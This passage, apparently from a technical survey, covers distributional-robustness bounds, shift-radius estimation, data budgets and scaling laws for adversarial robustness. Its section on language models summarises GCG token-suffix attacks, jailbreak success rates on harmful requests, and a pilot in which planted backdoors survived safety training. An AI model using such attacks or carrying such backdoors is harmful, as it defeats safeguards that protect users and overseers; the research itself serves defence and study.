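Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certificates and Wasserstein Distributional Attacks for Deep Neural Networks*, bound a classifier's robust risk between two straight lines. They use cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, which grows without limit as the probability given to the correct label approaches zero. They consider distributions within a Wasserstein-1 ball around the sample and keep labels fixed.

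With Euclidean distance, the slope of the upper line is √2 times the largest factor by which the network can stretch a difference between two inputs under any reachable pattern of active units. The √2 arises because a shift can raise a wrong label's score and lower the correct label's score at the same time.

The lower line comes from an explicit attack that moves a tiny share of the cases a very long way. The attack requires a direction in which an input can move indefinitely without changing which units are active. The slope of the lower line is the steepest rise in any such direction. If the steepest direction overall is one of these, the two lines coincide and the robust risk is exactly linear. Le and colleagues show the two lines matching on a network with two inputs, two outputs and eight hidden units. For a large network, computing the upper line still requires a search over patterns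 of active units.

They also give a case in which the exact global constant is twice what the bound needs. The loss is |x| for x between −1 and 1, and rises with slope 0.5 further out. The only training case is at x = 2. The steepest slope is 1, but reaching the steep part from x = 2 means first lowering the loss, so the robust risk rises by just 0.5 per unit of radius, however large the radius.

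For networks with smooth activation functions, Le and colleagues state similar linear upper and lower bounds, using the steepest slope at any single input. Their lower bound cannot hold at every radius for every such network. For example, a network of tanh units has bounded outputs, so its cross-entropy loss has a maximum, which a rising line eventually exceeds. The upper bound does not have this problem.

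For a transformer with H layers and an input of size n, the derived upper bound on the Lipschitz constant L grows as n^(H/2), because the bound for each attention layer grows as √n and the layer bounds multiply. With n = 1,000 and 12 layers, that factor is 10¹⁸, before counting any constants that depend on the weights. The result proves that a finite L exists under its assumptions, but the value is too large to be useful in a three-term bound.

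### When no finite constant exists

The usual way to remove the jump in a plain error count is to replace it with a loss based on the margin, which is the score of the correct label minus the highest other score. The loss is 1 when the margin is zero or negative, 0 when it is at least γ, and linear in between. This loss is never lower than the error count, so an upper bound on it is also an upper bound on the error rate.

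If a network's scores have a Lipschitz constant of l, the margin changes by at most √2 · l per unit of distance. *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* uses this bound to certify individual predictions. With this bound, the new loss has L = √2 · l/γ. With l = 1 and γ = 2.83, L is 0.5, as in the running example. A larger γ lowers L but raises the empirical error, because more correct answers fall short of the required margin. A changed label can move the loss from 0 to 1, so L stays at 0.5 only if a change of label counts as at least two units of distance.

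Attention, the operation that lets a transformer combine different parts of its input, can be infinitely steep without any jump. In the basic dot-product form, each item becomes a weighted average of all the items. The weights come from applying softmax to the products of that item with each of the others and with itself. Take three items that are single numbers, s, R and −R, and set all the learned weights to 1. At s = 0, the three items get equal weight and the first item's new value is 0. As s increases, weight moves from −R to R at a rate proportional to R, and each bit of weight that moves changes the average by an amount proportional to R. The output therefore rises at a rate of

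**2R²/3 + 1/3.**

This is 6.3 for R = 3 and 600 for R = 30. If inputs can be arbitrarily large, there is no finite L.

Bounding the inputs fixes this. Chu treats attention as a product of two factors and gives a rule for products that works only when both factors are bounded. Layer normalisation, which rescales each item to a standard size, keeps the inputs to attention bounded, but it can have a large Lipschitz constant itself. It divides each item by a square root that measures the item's size, with a small number c added under the root to avoid division by zero. Near zero, it stretches differences by a factor of 1/√c, which is about 316 if c = 0.00001.

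In text generation, the loss can jump again. Under greedy decoding, a language model always picks the most probable next token (a word or part of a word). If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny change in their scores can change which one the model picks. All the text that follows may then change too, and the loss can go from 0 to 1.

Sampling removes the jump if the model draws each token at random according to its probabilities and the loss is defined as the average over draws. With two candidate tokens, the probability of choosing one is a sigmoid of the difference in their scores divided by the temperature T. The maximum slope of this probability with respect to the score difference is 1/(4T), which is 0.25 at T = 1 and 2.5 at T = 0.1. As T approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding and the maximum slope grows without limit.

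The changes can add up over a long text. If each of 1,000 tokens contributes up to 0.25 per unit of distance, the bound on L is 250. The guarantee covers only the average over sampled outputs, so it does not apply to greedy decoding.

If distance is the number of edited words, the Lipschitz constant L is finite even for greedy decoding. Any two different texts are at least one unit apart, so L is at most 1 for losses between 0 and 1. But if L is 1, any one-word edit could raise the loss from 0 to 1 without violating the bound.

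### Estimating the radius from unlabelled data

To estimate ρ, an engineer can compare inputs collected in deployment with the training inputs. For two samples of equal size, the Wasserstein-1 distance is the smallest average distance that any one-to-one pairing of their inputs can achieve. Yao, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledgeable Language Models as Black-Box Optimizers for Personalized Medicine*, note that classical algorithms can take time proportional to n³, where n is the sample size, so ten times as many inputs can take a thousand times as long.

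One way to estimate the shift radius is to train a critic, a model with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 that gives high scores to a sample from one distribution and low scores to a sample from the other. By Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, the difference between its average scores on the two samples is at most the Wasserstein-1 distance between them. An imperfect critic therefore underestimates that distance, which can make a safety guarantee understate the penalty from the shift.

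Yao and colleagues use the critic to keep a language model's proposed treatments close to treatments on record, because the model that predicts patients' responses is less reliable for treatments unlike those. Their critic compares only treatments, so if the response model was trained on patients at one hospital and is used at another, the measured distance leaves out the change in patients.

Sampling error pushes the estimated distance up. Even two samples from the same distribution differ, and on average the distance between samples is at least the distance between the distributions. The excess can be very large in high dimensions. Suppose every image shows the same scene, and each of its 3,072 colour values has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. Any two images then lie about 0.02 × √6,144 = 1.57 apart. With 10,000 images in each sample and no shift, the estimated distance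 would be about 1.5. At L = 0.5, this error would add about 0.75 to the bound.

Comparing two halves of the training data shows roughly how much of an estimate is noise. Subtracting that amount gives a more realistic figure, but not a guaranteed upper limit. For a guarantee, the engineer has to *add* an allowance for the sampling error in each of the two samples.

Unlabelled data also cannot reveal a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers. Suppose a car crosses into a country where a familiar road sign has a different meaning but everything looks the same. The distance between the two distributions of images is zero, but if the sign appears in 20% of scenes and the system used to be right on all of them, its risk rises by 0.2. The distance between the distributions of *labelled* cases does include the change. If a changed label counts as two units, that distance is 0.4,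 and with L = 0.5 the penalty is 0.2, which equals the actual rise in risk.

Even a modest number of labelled cases from the place of use would reveal the problem. With 1,000 such cases, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% confidence that a finished model's risk is at most 0.039 above its average loss on them. This bound does not require L or ρ, but it applies only to the distribution the cases came from.

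### Learned and validated radii

If an engineer has met many similar problems, a model can learn to predict the radius. In *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, Junjie Guo simulates thousands of tasks with known true distributions, measures the distance from the centre of the ball to the true distribution for each task, and trains a model to predict that distance from the task's features.

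A second step, split conformal calibration, corrects the predictions. On a separate set of tasks, Guo lists how far each true distance exceeded its prediction, from smallest to largest, takes the value about 95% of the way up the list, and adds it to every new prediction. The ball then contains the true distribution with at least 95% probability, if the new task comes from the same mix as the calibration tasks.

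Guo tested this on 25,000 newsvendor problems, in which a shop chooses how much to order before it knows demand. One of the three methods centred the ball on the sample and set the radius with the bootstrap, which redraws cases from the sample to see how much it varies. The other two centred the ball on a fitted model of demand.

| Method | Ball contained the truth | Mean radius | Mean extra cost of the order |
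|---|---|---|---|
| Sample centre, bootstrap radius | 91.1% | 6.5 | 0.68 |
| Fitted centre, calibrated radius | 95.5% | 10.0 | 1.22 |
| Fitted centre, fixed radius | 99.1% | 26.6 | 1.22 |

With calibration, coverage met its target on average but ranged from 84% to 98% across combinations of demand distribution and sample size. Calibration did not improve the orders. The last two rows have the same extra cost because, in this problem, the radius adds the same amount to the worst-case cost of every order. When Guo compared seven candidate radii by their performance on held-out tasks, all seven tied in each of 100 settings.

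*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression* (Zhang, Mao and Wang, 2026) gives a formula that explains the tie. The newsvendor's best order is a quantile of demand. When the developer estimates a quantile from other variables, the Wasserstein-1 penalty is the product of the radius, a constant and the size of the coefficient vector. Without other variables, that size is fixed, so the radius cannot affect the choice of order.

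Cross-validation, which picks the radius that performs best on held-out data, therefore does not help with such problems. For other problems, it can tune the radius to the sampling error, but if the held-out data come from the training distribution, the chosen radius contains no information about a later shift.

Zhang, Mao and Wang also derive an explicit radius that shrinks like n^(−1/2), apart from a logarithmic factor, and does not require very light tails. But its constants are so large that, for a median with one predictor and 10,000 cases, the radius is more than 6, which is too large to be useful if outcomes typically vary by about one unit.

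Learned radii can fail badly when the new task differs from the old ones. Guo compared a calibrated ball around the sample with a ball centred on the distribution that a neural network predicts from other variables. Each condition had 1,000 tasks, and the target was again 95%.

| New tasks | Network centre | Sample centre |
|---|---|---|
| Within the range seen before | 94.7% | 95.3% |
| Predictor values below that range | 91.0% | 95.5% |
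| Predictor values above that range | 76.2% | 95.5% |
| Network's assumptions wrong | 19.4% | 68.9% |

An added safety margin raised the network's overall figure only from 70% to 81%. These percentages depend on an approximation to the Wasserstein distance. In ten checks on portfolio problems, a similar approximation differed from the exact distance by 25% on average, so small differences in the table mean little. The drop to 19.4% is too large to dismiss as approximation error.

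A radius can also adapt during use. In a simulated run of 1,500 steps with abrupt and gradual changes, a rule that kept adjusting the radius covered the truth 94.9% of the time, compared with 59.3% for a rule calibrated once. The adaptive rule needed 123 observations to recover from the abrupt change, and the stated guarantee may be false during such a delay.

### Choosing the distance

Changing the units of distance does not affect the bound. If L is 0.5 per metre and ρ is 0.2 metres, the penalty is 0.10. In centimetres, L is 0.005 per centimetre and ρ is 20 centimetres, which gives the same penalty.

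The bound depends on which inputs count as close. Suppose each case has two features, a and b, and the loss can change by up to 0.5 per unit of a and 0.3 per unit of b. If we measure distance as the change in a plus w times the change in b, L is the larger of 0.5 and 0.3/w. The table shows the penalty for a shift that changes only one feature, by 0.2 in every case.

| Weight w | L | Penalty if b shifts by 0.2 | Penalty if a shifts by 0.2 |
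|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.06 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 3 × 0.02 = 0.06 | 3 × 0.2 = 0.60 |

The best weight here is 0.6, which matches each feature's weight to its effect on the loss. Each penalty then equals the largest rise in loss that its shift could cause. Giving b too little weight reduces the measured size of shifts in b, but it also raises L, which makes the penalty for a shift in a six times too large.

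For images, the sum of pixel changes is a poor guide to changes in the loss. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel can produce a large distance without changing the correct answer or the system's output, while an adversarial change too small to see can flip the output. An engineer can instead measure distance between the outputs of the network's last hidden layer. The loss depends on the image only through those outputs and the label, so the coupling proof still works, and L has to cover only the layers after that one. These outputs also usually have fewer dimensions than the image, which reduces the sampling error in ρ.

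In the extreme case, the engineer could define the distance between two cases as the difference in their losses. L would then be 1, and the penalty would be the smallest this method can give. But to find ρ, the engineer would have to know the losses in deployment, and would then not need a bound.

### Tests against measured error

In *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021) found a quantity for which L is known without analyzing the network. They define a classifier's average robustness as the average distance from a case to the nearest input that the classifier gets wrong. Moving a case by one unit changes its distance by at most one unit, so L = 1 for every classifier. If two distributions have the same share of each label, a classifier's average robustness differs between them by at most the Wasserstein-1 distance between the two distributions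 within each label, averaged over labels.

They used this result to choose among generative models as sources of synthetic training images. The Wasserstein distance was too hard to estimate from samples, so they trained a discriminator to tell synthetic images from real ones while an adversary altered both. The closer the two distributions are, the faster the discriminator's accuracy falls to 50% as the alterations grow. Four times the area between the accuracy curve and the 50% line is a lower bound on the Wasserstein distance.

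This measure correctly ranked the generative models by how well robustness carried over to real images, while FID, a standard score for the quality of synthetic images, did not. An ordinary discriminator couldn't rank them either, because a network with only four layers could tell every synthetic source from real images with nearly 100% accuracy. Training with the synthetic images raised accuracy under attack by up to 7.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The experiment supports using transport distances to rank data sources, but it does not test whether Lρ predicts how much the loss rises.

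Le and colleagues measured how much error a given amount of transport can cause. They attacked published classifiers that others had trained to resist adversarial examples. For each image, their strongest attack estimates the distance to the nearest misclassified version. It then uses the allowed transport on the images that need the least change to be misclassified. The table gives the accuracy of one classifier per image collection. Distance is the largest change to any colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

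| Images and radius | No attack | Limit on every image | Wasserstein-2 | Wasserstein-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.7% | 73.7% | 46.5% | 32.9% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 73.9% | 39.2% | 10.9% | 6.7% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.6% | 59.7% | 31.0% | 18.0% |

The column for a limit on every image reports robustness in the usual way, but its figures are much too optimistic for a Wasserstein-1 ball of the same radius. Most of the damage comes from choosing which images to change. On the CIFAR-10 classifier, the attack that made this choice reduced accuracy to 32.9%. Accuracy was 65.3% under an attack that instead shifted half of every image's weight to a copy altered by up to twice the per-image limit.

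An adversary with full knowledge of the network constructed these shifts, and a change in weather or cameras of the same size may do far less harm. But the bound has to cover the adversarial shifts too, so they set a minimum for L. On CIFAR-10, the error rate rose by 0.608 at a radius of 0.031, so any linear bound that starts from this classifier's ordinary error rate must have a slope of at least 19.

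## Calculating how much robustness data can buy

More training data shrinks the complexity term in the three-term bound but leaves the shift penalty unchanged. For the vision system in the running example, the shift penalty is already larger than the complexity term at 10,000 cases, so more data can lower the bound only a little.

### The data budget

The table varies only the number of training cases. The empirical error stays at 0.05, the class size at a million models, δ at 0.05, L at 0.5 and ρ at 0.2.

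| Training cases | Complexity term | Shift penalty | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.029 | 0.10 | 0.179 |
| 100,000 | 0.009 | 0.10 | 0.159 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.003 | 0.10 | 0.153 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.151 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.10 | 0.150 |

Increasing the number of cases from 10,000 to a million lowers the bound by 0.026. Lowering L from 0.5 to 0.37 would lower it by the same amount with no new data.

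To find the number of cases for a given target, solve the bound for n:

**n = ( ln|H| + ln(1/δ) ) / ( 2 × (target − empirical error − Lρ)² ).**

The numerator here is 16.81. A target of 0.16 leaves 0.01 for the complexity term, and getting the term that small takes about 84,000 cases. A target of 0.151 leaves 0.001, which takes about 8.4 million cases. A target of 0.15 or below leaves nothing for the term, so no number of cases is enough.

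A class of a million models is tiny for neural networks. A network with a million 16-bit weights belongs to a class with ln|H| of about 11 million, and a complexity term of 0.029 would then require about 6.6 billion cases. Complexity measures that count near-identical models as one can give a lower figure, but they don't change the floor of 0.15.

The table is also slightly optimistic because it holds the empirical error at 0.05. A small sample is easier to fit than a large one, so the lowest empirical error in a fixed class tends to rise as the sample grows. At 10,000 cases, the developer knows with 95% confidence only that the model's risk is at most 0.079. If a very large sample showed the risk to be exactly 0.079, the bound would still be 0.179, because the higher measured error would offset the smaller allowance for sampling error.

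### Labelled data from the place of use

Training on data from deployment can reduce the shift penalty itself. Suppose a share λ of the training cases comes from the deployment distribution Q and the rest from P. A transport plan from this mixture to Q can leave the cases from Q in place and move only those from P, so the distance falls from ρ to (1 − λ)ρ. With λ = 30%, the distance in the running example falls from 0.20 to 0.14, and the penalty from 0.10 to 0.07.

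Sehwag and colleagues prove the same factor for their measure of average robustness, the distance to the nearest input that a classifier gets wrong. They considered mixing a few real images into a large synthetic set, where the factor hardly matters. With 50,000 real images and 10 million synthetic ones, λ is about half a percent.

The saving in the whole bound is usually smaller than the saving in the penalty, because the new cases also enter the empirical error. Take the system with a loss of 0.02 on clear scenes and 0.32 on foggy ones. Training data had 10% fog and deployment has 30%, so the mixture has 16%. The same model's average loss on the mixture is 0.068, up from 0.05, and the bound is

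0.068 + 0.029 + 0.07 = 0.167.

The penalty fell by 0.03, but the bound fell by only 0.012. The drop in the bound is 30% of the slack in the original penalty, which allowed for a rise of 0.10 when the actual rise was 0.06. If the penalty had been exact, mixing would not have lowered the bound for an unchanged model. Any further gain has to come from retraining, if the system learns to handle fog from the extra foggy scenes.

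It may be better to use the deployment data alone. With 841 labelled cases from Q, the complexity term is 0.10 and there is no shift penalty. If training still reaches an empirical error of 0.05, the bound is 0.15, the same as for unlimited data from P. Testing the old model on the 841 cases instead would give about the same bound, 0.152, which is an average loss of about 0.11 plus an allowance of 0.042 for sampling error.

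These savings apply to only one deployment distribution. The mixture lies up to λρ away from P, so a shift of size ρ in some other direction may be (1 + λ)ρ from the mixture. With λ = 30%, the penalty for such a shift can reach 0.13. A developer who collects data for one expected shift can therefore get a weaker guarantee against other shifts.

### Synthetic and adversarial data

A generative model can supply as many cases as the developer wants, but they come from the model's own distribution. If that distribution is a distance w from P, a system trained only on synthetic cases has a shift penalty of up to L(w + ρ). In the running example, unlimited synthetic data removes the complexity term of 0.029 and adds 0.5w, so it lowers the bound only if w is below about 0.058. Checking that w is this small requires real data, and a great deal of it in high dimensions.

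The choice of generator matters in practice too. Sehwag and colleagues drew a million images from each of seven generators imitating CIFAR-10, trained a classifier adversarially on each set, and tested it on real images under attack. The best generator, a diffusion model, gave 53.1% accuracy, compared with 48.7% from training on the 50,000 real images. The other six gave between 32.4% and 45.0%, despite supplying twenty times as many images as the real set.

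With a larger network, adding the diffusion model's images to the real ones gave the 7.5-point gain mentioned earlier. Adding images from StyleGAN, another generator, lowered accuracy under attack from 53.1% to 52.5%. On a reduced-resolution version of ImageNet, a much more varied dataset, the diffusion model's images added only 0.3 points.

Adversarial training adds copies of the training cases, altered in the way that raises the loss most. The developer can use these copies to estimate the adversarial risk, which uses the highest loss within a distance r of each case. The copies do not increase n in the complexity term, because they are not independent draws from P. The adversarial losses also lie between 0 and 1, so the complexity term is the same as before. For a class of a million models and 10,000 cases, the adversarial risk is at most its average on the sample plus 0.029.

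That guarantee needs no Lipschitz constant. It covers only shifts in which no case moves further than r, and it requires the true highest loss near each case. An attack may not find that loss, so the measured average may be too low.

### How more data can lower sensitivity

So far L has been a fixed limit for the whole class, but the trained model's own constant can change with n. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, analysed a problem simple enough to follow this change exactly.

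Each case is a list of d numbers, which vary around a fixed pattern in the first class and around its negative in the second. The learner reverses the sign of the cases from the second class, averages all the training cases, and uses the result as weights. It then classifies a new case by the sign of the weighted sum of its numbers.

For a concrete version, let the pattern be 1 in every position, with d = 10,000 and noise of standard deviation 5 on each number. Divide the weighted sum by d to get a score. A new case from the positive class then scores about 1 on average. An attacker who can change every number by up to 0.25 can lower the score by 0.25 times the average size of a weight, so that average size is the Lipschitz constant of the score. The approximate results are:

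| Training cases | Average size of a weight | Ordinary error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.07 | under 0.1% | 50% |
| 2 | 2.93 | under 0.1% | 7% |
| 4 | 2.15 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 25 | 1.17 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

One case is enough for almost perfect ordinary accuracy, because the noise in 10,000 weights largely cancels in the sum. The noise doesn't cancel under attack, because the attacker can push each number in whichever direction its weight makes harmful. Averaging more cases removes noise from the weights and lowers the constant towards its lower limit of 1.

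Schmidt and colleagues let the noise grow as d^(1/4), which keeps the ordinary problem solvable from a single case. The noise left in the weights after n cases is proportional to d^(1/4)/√n. To withstand changes of size ε, the learner must keep ε times this noise below a constant, so n must grow as ε²√d. They also prove that no learning method can do much better, because with fewer than about ε²√d/ln d cases, the expected error under attack is close to one half.

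This lower bound also applies to distribution shift. The attacker in the proof adds the same change to every case in a class, without looking at the trained classifier. A fixed shift of each class therefore does the same damage.

The amount of data needed for robustness depends heavily on the distribution. In a second problem, every number in the input is either +1 or −1, as in black-and-white images. Linear classifiers again need far more data for robustness than for ordinary accuracy. But a classifier that first rounds each number to +1 or −1 removes small changes, so it needs no more data than ordinary learning does.

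Schmidt and colleagues also saw a data shortage when they trained on real images. Their adversarially trained network fitted the CIFAR-10 training set completely, even under attack. On new images, its accuracy was 87% without an attack and 47% with one.

The extra cases do not all need labels. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) returned to the first problem. They trained an ordinary classifier, which was accurate but fragile, and used it to predict labels for a large unlabelled set. They then trained a final classifier on those predicted labels. This method needs only as many labelled cases as ordinary accuracy requires. The number of unlabelled cases it needs grows at the same rate as Schmidt and colleagues found for labelled ones.

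"Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness" added 500,000 unlabelled photographs to CIFAR-10 and used adversarial training on the enlarged set. Accuracy under the strongest attack tested was 62.5%, compared with 55.4% for the same kind of training without the extra images. Ordinary training on the enlarged set gave 96.4% accuracy without an attack and 0% with one, so the extra data made the network robust only when the training method rewarded stable predictions.

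In a test on photographs of house numbers, adding 531,000 images with their labels removed raised accuracy under attack by 4 to 10 points, and restoring the true labels added at most one more point. The relevance of the added data matters more than its labels. In the theoretical problem, if only half of the unlabelled cases are relevant to the task, the learner needs twice as many relevant cases as it would if all of them were, and so four times as many cases in total.

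### How many cases robust learning needs in general

For a finite class, the union bound covers the highest loss near each case without requiring more data. Infinite classes are harder because, as Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025) note in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, a class with a small VC dimension can have an arbitrarily larger one when an error anywhere near a case counts as an error. The usual bound then gives no useful guarantee for a model that did well under attack on the sample.

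In 2019, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro found classes of VC dimension 1 that no method can learn robustly if it must output a member of the class. They also gave a method that succeeds by outputting a predictor from outside the class, but their bound on the number of training examples it needs was exponential in the VC dimension d.

Ashtiani and colleagues avoid the exponential by relaxing the goal. Their learner has to be robust to changes of size r, but they compare it with the best model in the class for changes of size (1 + γ)r. When some model in the class handles the larger changes perfectly, a simple method can run robust training once at the larger radius, then give each new input the label that the trained model assigns to most of the input's close neighbourhood. The number of training cases needed grows in proportion to the VC dimension and also depends on the number of input dimensions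 and on ln(1/γ).

In August 2026, Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, removed both the relaxation and the extra dependence. The method combines robust training with bagging, a standard technique from the 1990s:

1. Pick a random number t between n/4 and n − 1.
2. Draw t cases, with replacement, from the first t training cases.
3. Find a model in the class with the lowest error under attack on that sample.
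4. Repeat many times, and classify new inputs by majority vote.

If some model in the class makes no errors under attack, then with probability at least 1 − δ the vote's error under attack is at most a constant times

**( d + ln(1/δ) ) / n.**

Doubling the data halves this bound. Raising the VC dimension from 10 to 20 roughly doubles the data required, whereas a bound proportional to 2^d would rise about a thousandfold. If no model in the class is perfect, the excess error over the best model shrinks roughly as √(d/n), up to logarithmic factors.

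The vote works because different models fail on different changes. In almost every case, some permitted change may fool a single robustly trained model. But Montasser proves that, on average over cases, even the most damaging change fools only a small fraction of the models trained on different samples. An attacker has to choose one change for all the models, so the majority usually classifies the changed case correctly.

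This robustness requires more computation, because the number of training runs grows with the dual VC dimension, which measures how many ways a set of models can disagree about a single input. For linear classifiers it equals d, but in the worst case it is 2^(d+1) − 1, or 2,047 for d = 10. Montasser also constructs classes for which any method that relies on robust training needs at least that many runs. With fewer runs, the method's error under attack exceeds 20% with probability at least one third, however many cases it has.

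The theorem assumes that each run finds the true minimum of the loss under attack, which adversarial training of a deep network only approximates. It also measures success against the best model in the class, which may itself be fragile.

### Scaling laws for images

Theory gives rates for idealised learners. To see what scale does for real networks, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, adversarially trained image classifiers with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images. They fitted the loss, which mixes performance with and without an attack, by the formula

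**loss = A/N^a + B/D^b + E,**

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of images. B and E depend on the quality of the synthetic images, measured by FID. As D grows, the second term vanishes and E remains. Poorer images leave a higher floor, much as a larger distance between training and deployment data does in the three-term bound.

The researchers used the fitted law to divide computing power between model and data, and trained a network that reached 74% accuracy under attack, three points above the previous record. Training used 300 million synthetic images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The law predicts that accuracy levels off near 90% and that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many as this network used.

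Part of that ceiling comes from the test. In a small study, people also scored about 90% on the attacked images, because roughly a tenth of them no longer looked like their original label. No amount of data can teach a classifier to give those images the label scored as correct.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 existing vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The attacks did not use the models' internals, and included colour changes, geometric masks over the image, common image corruptions and artistic renditions. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified images that a model misclassifies after the attack.

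Tenfold more data was associated with a success rate 3.2 percentage points lower. But models trained on more data also tend to be larger. When Zimmerli and colleagues separated the two effects, tenfold more data accounted for a drop of only 0.46 points, and tenfold more parameters for a drop of 12.5. By that estimate, a hundredfold increase in data alone lowers the success rate by less than one point. These are correlations among models that also differ in design and training method, so neither figure is a reliable forecast for a particular system. Theorems linking smooth fits to extra parameters offer one possible explanation for the effect of size.

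Curating the training data often made up for having less of it. The most robust model, the largest version of DINOv2, was trained on 142 million selected images, and attacks against it succeeded 10.3% of the time. The closest web-trained models used about 155 times as many images and did slightly worse.

Zimmerli and colleagues also fine-tuned an older network, ResNet50, on images with geometric masks. The extra data protected it against masks of new shapes, sizes and rotations, but not against masks in new colours.

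### Scaling in language models

For language models, size alone gives less reliable protection. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Pythia and Qwen2.5 models to classify text. The Pythia models ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. The main attack, GCG, adds ten tokens to the end of a text and uses the model's gradients to choose tokens that change its answer.

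On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam detection, increasing model size from 124 million to 6.7 billion parameters made the attack *more* successful. On a task that compares the lengths of two words, model size made no visible difference.

Robustness also depends on the kind of attack. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) compared Qwen2.5 chat models of 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on harmful requests. It reported that the larger models were much harder to break with GCG, which takes a lot of computation, but nearly as easy to break with JailBroken, which takes little.

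Adversarial training had a more consistent effect. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model to make 200 new examples, then trained it on 1,000 examples drawn from clean text and the pool of attacked examples. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds cut it to below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation overall, because attacking and training on each example requires more computation in a larger model.

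Attackers can also use more computation. On the spam task, doubling both sides' computation favoured the attacker at each model size. This advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually require less computation than attack if the trend continues.

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed the Pythia data using a preregistered plan. The amount of computation adversarial training needs to bring the attack's success rate under 10% grows as the number of parameters to the power 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78). A model ten times as large therefore needs about four times as much computation for adversarial training. Pretraining that model takes about ten times as much computation, because all Pythia models were trained on about the same amount of text, so adversarial training is a smaller share of the total for larger models.

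This exponent may be too low for larger models. Canale shows that if the total cost is a sum of several power laws, the fastest-growing one gradually comes to make up most of the total, so a line fitted to small models underestimates the slope at large sizes. In a pilot study on Qwen2.5 models of up to 72 billion parameters, the cost of correcting risky stated dispositions grew with an exponent of 0.48 overall, but the slope approached 1 at the largest sizes.

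Robustness to one attack carried over only partly to others. Howe and colleagues trained Pythia models to resist an attack that adds tokens at the end of the text, then tested them with the tokens in other positions. With the tokens 90% of the way through the text, large models kept most of their robustness and small ones kept less. With the tokens at the beginning, no model of any size was reliably robust.

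In a pilot, Canale planted a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off) in models of five sizes. When the trigger was known and appeared in the training data, 128 to 256 examples removed the behaviour. When the trigger was unknown, the backdoor survived safety training at four of the five sizes.

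## Lowering sensitivity, and what it costs in accuracy and model size

A developer can reduce the shift penalty Lρ by training a model whose loss changes less when a case changes. Lipschitz regularisation does this directly. Instead of minimising the empirical error alone, it minimises

**empirical error + ρL,**

where L is the model's own Lipschitz constant. The sum is the three-term bound without the complexity term, which is the same for every model in the class. For the unbounded convex losses discussed earlier, this sum is exactly what DRO minimises over a Wasserstein-1 ball around the training sample. For other losses, it is an upper bound.

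The exact L of a deep network is impractical to compute, so developers penalise or fix the norms of the layers instead. More, Das and colleagues list several such methods in *Does Order Matter* (2026), including Parseval networks and Lipschitz-margin training. Von Berg, Fono and colleagues point out in *The Price of Robustness* (2026) that the constant of a classifier's scores means little by itself. Halving every score halves the constant without changing any decision. Lipschitz-margin training therefore requires a margin that is large relative to the constant.

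### When lower sensitivity costs accuracy

A less sensitive model is less accurate if similar cases need different outputs. Take two equally common training cases at a distance t from each other, with correct outputs 0 and 1. The loss is the absolute error, and only the inputs can shift. A model that fits both cases exactly must change its output by 1 over the distance t, so its slope is at least 1/t. If the developer limits the slope to a smaller value l, the two outputs differ by at most lt, and the average error is at least (1 − lt)/2. Regularised training then minimises

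**(1 − lt)/2 + ρl.**

Each extra unit of slope lowers the first term by t/2 and raises the second by ρ. Training therefore fits both cases exactly if ρ is below t/2 and produces a constant output if ρ is above it. With t = 0.5 and ρ = 0.2, the two terms sum to 0.4 for the exact fit and 0.5 for a constant output. Raising ρ to 0.3 increases the sum for the exact fit to 0.6 but leaves the sum for the constant output at 0.5.

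No model, however capable, could avoid this switch, because a shift of size t/2 can move both cases to the point midway between them, where the input no longer determines which output is correct. Capability and robustness conflict here because the shift is large compared with the distance between cases that need different outputs.

### Ordinary training, DRO and robust satisficing

Li and colleagues compare ordinary training with DRO and with a newer method, robust satisficing, which Long and co-workers proposed in 2023. In robust satisficing, the developer first decides how much extra training loss, ε, is acceptable. The method then looks for a decision and the smallest number k such that, for every distribution Q,

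**risk under Q ≤ lowest empirical error + ε + k × (distance from Q to the sample).**

The number k measures fragility. It is never more than L, and a larger ε can make it smaller.

All three methods have a bound on their excess loss over the best decision for a new distribution Q. The bounds differ in two terms:

| Method | Sensitivity to the shift | Price of robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | L × distance from P to Q | none |
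| DRO with radius r | L × distance from Q to the ball of radius r around P | How much a shift of size r can raise the risk of the best decision for P |
| Robust satisficing | k × distance from P to Q | ε |

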